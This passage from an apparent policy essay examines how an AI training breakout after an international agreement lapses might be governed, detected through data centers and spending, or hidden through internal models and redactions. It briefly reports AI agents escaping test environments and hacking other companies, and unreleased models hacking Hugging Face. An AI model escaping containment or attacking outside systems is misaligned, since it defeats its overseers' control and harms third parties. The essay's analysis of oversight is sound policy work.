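Amodei wants the government to have that power. He proposed a law requiring frontier labs to assess risks, accept outside testing and let evaluators work inside the labs. It would let the government block risky training and would make labs wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause. That wait would use up between a quarter and a third of the 8.6-month window in Gan's model, so a government that feared a foreign rival would be tempted to waive it.

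Support for slowing down extends beyond Anthropic. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter asking the government to back international work on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported Amodei's September call for a slowdown.

According to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026), Sacks called the November proposal "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation for its own benefit. He may have a point, because the largest labs can withstand tests and waiting periods that would hurt a smaller competitor. But Anthropic would be giving officials who had already banned it from federal work the power to stop its training, which would be a strange thing to want purely for commercial advantage.

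In this case a company asked for binding rules and one of the President's advisers objected, whereas takeover forecasts generally assume that the state will seek control and the companies will resist. Michael's threats suggest that at least some officials do want power over the labs, but prefer to use it case by case. As a result, companies can't tell what will trigger an order, and outsiders have little means of checking whether officials treat competing labs alike.

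### Whether companies can slow down together

If one lab's restraint achieves so little, several labs could agree to slow down together, but antitrust law makes that risky. On September 18 chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that their leaders' public support for slower development amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026).

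The subscribers have a difficult case if their only evidence is public statements. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that similar conduct by competitors is not enough to state a claim without facts that suggest an agreement. Other precedents generally protect companies that jointly ask the government for regulation, even regulation that would limit competition. A private pact to postpone training runs would carry much more legal risk for the companies, because an agreement to hold back output is a classic antitrust violation and successful plaintiffs can collect three times their losses.

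Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said that safety work didn't need to wait for one. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts who responded opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Ferguson could help provide that guidance, since the Federal Trade Commission enforces antitrust law and he sits on the Super Intelligence Force. Companies could also hold safety talks under the Defense Production Act's provision for government-sponsored agreements.

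After a lapse, each company could therefore restart alone without any antitrust problem, but companies that wanted to wait for one another would need help from the federal government or risk a lawsuit. If the government did nothing, a fast restart would be more likely.

### From peacetime bargaining to a treaty collapse

None of these episodes involved the most important decision in a breakout, which is when to resume training. In 2026 the administration and the companies both wanted the United States to lead in AI, but they fought over military use, safeguards and access. After a lapse they might disagree about whether to restart at all, and the record contains no case of a lab having to choose whether to obey officials who told it not to train.

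The record is more useful for judging how officials react to alarm. In early June the White House gave in to industry complaints about a general rule. A week and a half later, it responded to a warning about a specific model by restricting Anthropic within a day, despite the conflict this would cause with one of the country's most valuable companies. A treaty collapse would cause much greater alarm, but the response could go either way. Officials might restrict labs if they feared a dangerous model, as they did with Anthropic, or remove every obstacle in a lab's path if they feared a Chinese breakout.

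Restricting Anthropic also did fairly little harm, because Americans could use OpenAI's or Google's models in the meantime. Halting the only lab ahead of China would do far more. Officials might then prefer to put their own people inside the lab and let the work continue, which would be closer to Aschenbrenner's project than anything they did in 2026.

The parties would also be different by then. Several of the 2026 disputes involved one company on bad terms with one administration, and an agreement signed in 2029 could lapse under a President with no such history. After years of enforcing the agreement, the government would have inspectors, records of where the chips were, and perhaps a law against large training runs. The companies might have far more chips than they do now, and customers throughout the economy who could not easily do without their services.

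Wartime experience suggests that relations between government and industry can change quickly. In December 1940 the union leader Walter Reuther proposed using spare capacity in car factories to build 500 military planes a day. The carmakers called the plan impractical and went on making cars in large numbers through 1941. After the attack on Pearl Harbor, the government ordered an end to civilian car production, and the last cars left the assembly lines in February 1942. The companies kept their factories and earned money from military contracts, but they no longer decided what to build. By then Congress had declared war and given the President new emergency powers, but a President might have neither a declaration of war nor new powers after the collapse of an AI agreement.

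## How much of a company-led breakout could be kept secret

After an agreement collapsed, Washington could restrain or speed up only the training runs it knew about, and China could respond only to what it had noticed. Both governments could easily track data center construction, because satellites can see it and investors want to hear about it. Progress on models is much easier to hide than construction. By late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had models far stronger than any they had released, and Anthropic had withheld most of the best evidence about its pace of research from a public assessment. Federal officials had better access than the public, but mostly to finished models.

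### Data centers in plain view

In November 2025, Epoch AI launched a free map of the largest American AI data centers, based on satellite images, permits and other public sources. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (Epoch AI, 2025) explains how it estimates a site's power. Chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so a data center needs cooling equipment roughly in proportion to the power it draws. Epoch AI measures the chillers and cooling towers in high-resolution images and uses them to estimate the whole facility's power capacity. Dividing that by about 1.3 gives the power available to the computing equipment. A one-gigawatt site uses as much electricity as about a million American homes, so its cooling equipment is large.

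Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes two other visible signs, backup generators and a substation. The generators usually stand in a row beside the building. The substation has to be nearby because even a site that starts on its own power almost always joins the grid later. According to Epoch AI, the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, which gives observers plenty of time to notice them.

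Thousands of people from many organizations also know about each large site, according to Epoch AI's late-2025 guide to data centers. They would include construction crews, local officials, and employees of utilities, lenders and equipment makers.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* warns against relying only on permits and company publications, and recommends satellite images as an independent check, including on compliance with future AI agreements. Its author had worked on Epoch AI's map, so the paper and the map don't independently confirm the method. Epoch AI has also studied a Huawei data center in China, which suggests that the method doesn't depend on American openness. China's government has its own satellites and can presumably watch American sites more closely than a research group can.

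Images reveal much less about what the chips are doing, and a picture of the roof can't show whether they are training a model or serving customers. Epoch AI estimates that Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, has 199,000 H100-equivalents and 237 megawatts for computing equipment. It names Google as the chips' owner but labels its guess that Google DeepMind uses them as speculative. By the third quarter of 2028, it expects the site to have 904,000 H100-equivalents and 395 megawatts. Computing power would grow 4.5-fold while electrical capacity grew by only two-thirds, because newer chips do more work per watt. Epoch AI accounts for this with data on chip availability and efficiency, which makes its compute estimates less certain than its power estimates.

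A government project would be just as visible. In *America's Superintelligence Project*, a report from the consultancy Gladstone AI, Harris and Harris (2025) considered how the United States might build superintelligence under federal protection. Everyone they consulted, including intelligence officers, Energy Department staff and hardware specialists, agreed that adversaries would notice the project's energy use. That judgment assumed a computing cluster in one region. Intelligence specialists said that a cluster spread across several states would have communication links too vulnerable to be practical.

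### Spending as a warning

A rival can learn of a buildup from company accounts before the chips arrive. Executives tell investors how much they plan to spend in the coming year, and quarterly reports then show how much they spent. Alphabet's purchase commitments and SpaceX's capacity forecast give even earlier notice. SpaceX and Anthropic sold shares to the public in 2026, so their accounts, which used to be private, are now public.

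Suppliers' sales also offer clues. TSMC publishes its revenue every month, and Nvidia's filings give the share of sales that comes from its largest customers, usually without naming them. Harris and Harris say that China is the only source of many prefabricated data center components, so a Chinese manufacturer may learn of an American project from a large order long before the spending appears in an American company's accounts. Harris and Harris also warn that local government records and freedom-of-information requests can reveal sensitive details about a site.

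These signs are harder to interpret than to collect. A rival would have to estimate how much spending ordinary demand could justify, then look for an excess. In the first half of 2026, when there was no agreement to break, the four largest spenders raised their guidance sharply, partly because of component prices. An analyst in Beijing who treated every surge as a breakout would have raised many false alarms.

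A spending surge is a much better warning of a breakout under an agreement that restricts building than under one that lets companies add chips freely. Suppose China's analysts start with a 5 percent chance that American companies are preparing a breakout, and think preparation would produce a surge 80 percent of the time. If companies can add chips freely, and surges happen 30 percent of the time without any preparation, seeing one should raise the analysts' estimate to only about 12 percent. If the agreement restricted construction, so that innocent surges happened only 5 percent of the time, a surge would raise it to about 46 percent.

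The warning would also come early, while the new data centers were still under construction. But a restart on chips already installed would need little new capital spending. It might show up later as lost cloud revenue or complaints from customers who couldn't get capacity. A 39-day training run could be over before the company published its next quarterly report.

Federal involvement would change financial disclosure only slightly. Securities rules let companies leave classified information out of their filings, which could conceal the purpose of a federal contract. But a lab's own research isn't normally classified, and tens of billions of dollars in extra spending would still affect the company's cash and debt.

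### Models that stay inside the labs

A model needs no building permit, and its developer can use it for months without telling anyone outside. The Axios report *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the companies. They said Anthropic and OpenAI had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that recent breakthroughs had shocked researchers. Many employees no longer believed these models could be released safely. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use, and some thought the companies should stop training new ones.

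The sources were anonymous, and the article doesn't measure the gap between internal and public models. But the companies' announcements support its central claim. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped solve hundreds of other problems. Outsiders learned what these models could do because the companies wanted to publish the results. If Anthropic had kept the proof secret, outsiders would have had much less reason to suspect that such a strong model existed.

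Accidents can also reveal a powerful model that a company uses only internally, because its effects may reach outsiders. Mills reports that unreleased models caused some of the industry's most serious safety incidents, including a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

The best evidence on how much a lab can withhold comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models. Anthropic gave it internal data on training, test scores for unreleased models, forecasts for a future model and interviews with staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the increase. Mowshowitz's commentary on the assessment,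 *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), gives the uncertainty range for the twofold estimate as about 1.3 to 3 times. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems.

Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the assessment, and METR could disclose whether the removals mattered to its findings. Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the details could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk. It also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even a complete copy would have left a reader unsure of Anthropic's exact pace.

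Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 had a public and a private version too. In the public one, Anthropic said that AI was not yet doubling the speed of its research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that in the private version the company put the speedup just below a factor of two, and that it thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low but called it plausible that the true figure was higher. This small difference matters near a threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

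Public models alone can make AI progress look slower than it is. Mowshowitz argues that someone who looked only at released models could reasonably see one jump in ability, with the Mythos model, and no lasting acceleration. The acceleration is much clearer when internal models are included. A foreign government that tracked only public releases could make the same mistake during a breakout.

An allied legislature has had little success getting the missing evidence. On November 27, a committee of the British House of Commons asked Anthropic about the redactions. On December 4, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, Pip White (2026), refused in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* to provide the full report, but accepted that this made METR's work harder to verify. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne (2026), replied the same day and asked for a confidential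 copy by December 11. He argued that commercial sensitivity might justify not publishing the material, but did not justify withholding it from a committee that had to judge the risks.

### What federal officials would know

Washington probably knows more than the public about models that are close to release. The National Security Agency has a key part in the voluntary testing program, and a senior official said the agency wanted access to all models (DiMolfetta, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*, August 2026). The agency's deputy director didn't say which companies were taking part. The program's framework is still secret (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*), so the public can't judge how much officials see, or how early.

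In September, the White House also asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold models back from British testers until American systems were secure, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). During a breakout, officials might make similar requests to keep allies from learning about a model, even one that companies had paid for.

Other parts of the government have had to ask for information after something went wrong. In August 2026, 51 House Democrats wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic asking them to explain how their AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other companies, and called for hearings (Stanciuc, 2026, *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic*). *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reports that the White House was working with companies at the time on safety measures that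 it kept secret, and that lawmakers criticized its strategy as improvised. Some executive branch officials evidently had information that members of Congress lacked.

The Federal Trade Commission can compel companies to hand over information. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that the commission demanded information from both companies in a consumer protection investigation. Curi (2026) reported on October 26, in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, that it had since demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Congress can also issue subpoenas, and Mowshowitz suggests using that power to get the full METR assessment.

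These arrangements, and two that would go further, differ most in when officials learn something.

| Arrangement | What officials can learn | When they learn it |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary testing before release | What a nearly finished model can do | After most of the training |
| Subpoenas | Documents and testimony on particular subjects | Usually after an incident |
| Letters from members of Congress | Whatever the company chooses to answer | Usually after an incident |
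| Mandatory reports on large training runs | The size of a run and its safety results | During training, or before it if the rule requires |
| Federal staff inside a lab | Training plans, internal tests and forecasts | Before and during training |

Officials would reliably learn of a restart in time to change it only through mandatory reports or staff inside the labs. In December 2026 no public federal rule required either, although the unpublished framework might provide for something similar. METR's access shows that a lab can give outsiders detailed information about its training without making it public. The frequency of such access would matter too, because if a lab's research had doubled in speed, a three-month gap between briefings would leave officials as far behind as a six-month gap did before.

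Harris and Harris found the government poorly informed in early 2025. One former researcher told them that officials didn't really know what was happening in the labs, and that some labs tried to stop technical staff they suspected of talking to the government. Dozens of people in government and industry complained that company policy teams filtered the information officials received. Officials are probably better informed now that the NSA tests models, but they still need to talk to the people training the next model, because the tests cover only finished ones.

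### Espionage and the case for federal protection

Harris and Harris claim that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every leading American lab. They interviewed more than 100 specialists, including lab researchers and former intelligence officers. A researcher at one lab described a running joke that it was "the leading Chinese AI lab" because China was probably spying on all its work. Another researcher had reported serious security weaknesses that management left unaddressed for months.

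Rivals could steal training methods as well as a model's weights. Researchers told Harris and Harris that some individual ideas could make training ten times more efficient, and that one expert could explain such an idea to another in ten minutes. In their hypothetical example, a rival with stolen methods could spend $1 billion to train a model that would otherwise cost $10 billion. Harris and Harris conclude that the United States has no real lead until its labs are secure, because progress at a badly protected lab may help China as much as America.

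In a company-led breakout, a lab could do the expensive research, and China could copy it as the lab neared success. Saboteurs could then delay the American work while Chinese companies finished theirs. Some of the security specialists Harris and Harris interviewed considered this the most likely outcome if the labs were left as they were.

The Gladstone report's evidence is hard to check. Most of its witnesses are anonymous, parts of it are redacted, and its claim that every lab is compromised seems to rest mainly on expert judgment of the labs' weak defenses and China's abilities. Public cases support some of the concern. A former Google engineer, for example, stole AI trade secrets. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* (2025) compares the labs' security to Swiss cheese, but it relies on the same report. The Gladstone report also dates from April 2025, and some labs had already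 improved their security by then.

Even a less alarming assessment would justify some federal help. In testimony published by the Hudson Institute, David Feith points out that the most sensitive American technology used to be mostly in government laboratories, military facilities and a few defense companies. Much of it is now in private firms, and Feith argues that counterintelligence has to extend to them. The government has information about foreign spies that companies can't get. Harris and Harris recommend that it regularly share this information with labs and have the NSA test the labs' defenses, neither of which requires a federal takeover.

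### Cost, talent and concentrated power

Full protection would be expensive and slow. Several teams studying the problem told Harris and Harris that a company probably couldn't upgrade an existing data center to resist a determined foreign government. A secure project would therefore need a new site, and would have to start building before the agreement lapsed or accept weaker security at first.

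Harris and Harris doubt that the government could pay for everything. They note that the $300 billion hyperscalers were expected to spend in 2025 was equal to almost a fifth of federal discretionary spending. The roughly $800 billion expected for 2026 would be close to half. They propose letting investors keep financing better models in return for a share of the profits, while the government pays for security, oversight and research on controlling AI. Much of the secret project's money would then still be private.

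Staffing a secret project might be harder than funding it. One senior researcher told Harris and Harris that well over half of frontier researchers were foreign-born, with a large share from China. Excluding them would make some kinds of espionage harder but could cripple the research. Security clearances are also slow, and researchers at a secure site would be constantly monitored, probably far from San Francisco. Harris and Harris expect many of the best researchers to accept this because they see the work as a calling. Some may, but others would have well-paid alternatives at companies outside the project.

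The government also has few employees who could supervise the work. In testimony published by Democrats on the House science committee, Tim Fist says the median federal scientist or engineer is over 45, while people who build the most capable models are often in their 20s. He adds that the median age was 25 on the Manhattan Project and 28 on Apollo, so the government has recruited young specialists before. Most of the energy, defense and security experts whom Harris and Harris consulted still didn't think it could run a frontier lab well day to day, and preferred that it supervise work done by companies.

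Secrecy also concentrates power. If only a small group knows what a model can do, few people can object to how that group uses it. Harris and Harris worry about both a lab's chief executive and a political appointee who gains control of a federal project. They suggest requiring several people to approve major decisions, protecting whistleblowers and letting overseers speak directly to researchers. Each measure means more people know the secrets, so a project can't have both the tightest secrecy and the strongest oversight.

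### Leaks and dissent

The Manhattan Project hid its purpose from most of its workforce, which exceeded 100,000 people at its peak, but the Soviet Union still learned its secrets. Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, two physicists at Los Alamos, passed details of the plutonium bomb to the Soviets, who tested a close copy in 1949. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, took this as a sign of secret work, and wrote to Stalin about it.

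Outsiders might notice a classified AI project if well-known researchers disappeared from public view and their labs stopped releasing models. Silence from a company would be a weaker sign, because labs already hold models back for safety and commercial reasons. But company secrets probably spread more easily. Researchers move between competing labs and have friends at them, and Harris and Harris say they heard about confidential training runs as early as 2020, when they were independent researchers. Company staff who leak may lose their jobs or be sued, whereas people who leak classified information can go to prison.

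Classification would do more to contain dissent than to stop foreign spies. In July 1945, 70 scientists working on the bomb signed a petition urging President Truman not to use it against Japan until the terms of surrender were public and Japan had refused them. The petition never reached him, and the government kept it secret for years. In 2026, by contrast, employees at Anthropic and OpenAI spoke to Axios in the same year as the breakthroughs that alarmed them. Several said they feared executives would put profits ahead of safety. If staff could still go to the press during a breakout, they might warn Congress and the public, but they would also alert Beijing to it.

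### Hidden from Beijing or from Washington

A breakout that needed large new data centers would be nearly impossible to hide from China, whoever was in charge. A restart on existing chips could take China by surprise, though perhaps not for long. Even temporary secrecy could be valuable. In one version of Gan's model, China has seven months to respond after a one-year pause, and four months of secrecy would use up more than half of that time. Secrecy would depend heavily on whether China had sources inside the lab. Federal counterintelligence might remove some of them, but the history of the atomic bomb suggests that a government project couldn't count on removing them all.

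Keeping Washington informed is much easier than keeping the work secret, because officials can know about the work without having to make it secret. A law could require labs to notify the government before a large training run and to admit federal staff who could speak freely to researchers. Neither measure would need new data centers or government ownership. Unless the unpublished framework already provides for this, a lab could begin a run after a lapse and decide when to tell officials. The Chinese government might then learn of the run before the White House did, if Chinese spies are as well placed as Harris and Harris believe.

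Even with full federal access, only some officials might know about a breakout. As a senator in 1943, Truman began asking about a huge war plant in Washington State, but stopped when the Secretary of War told him it was secret. The plant was making plutonium for the atomic bomb, and Truman didn't get a full account of the project until after he became President in April 1945. A President and a few intelligence officials could likewise know everything about an AI breakout while most of Congress, including the members voting on its funding or on a law to stop it, knew very little.
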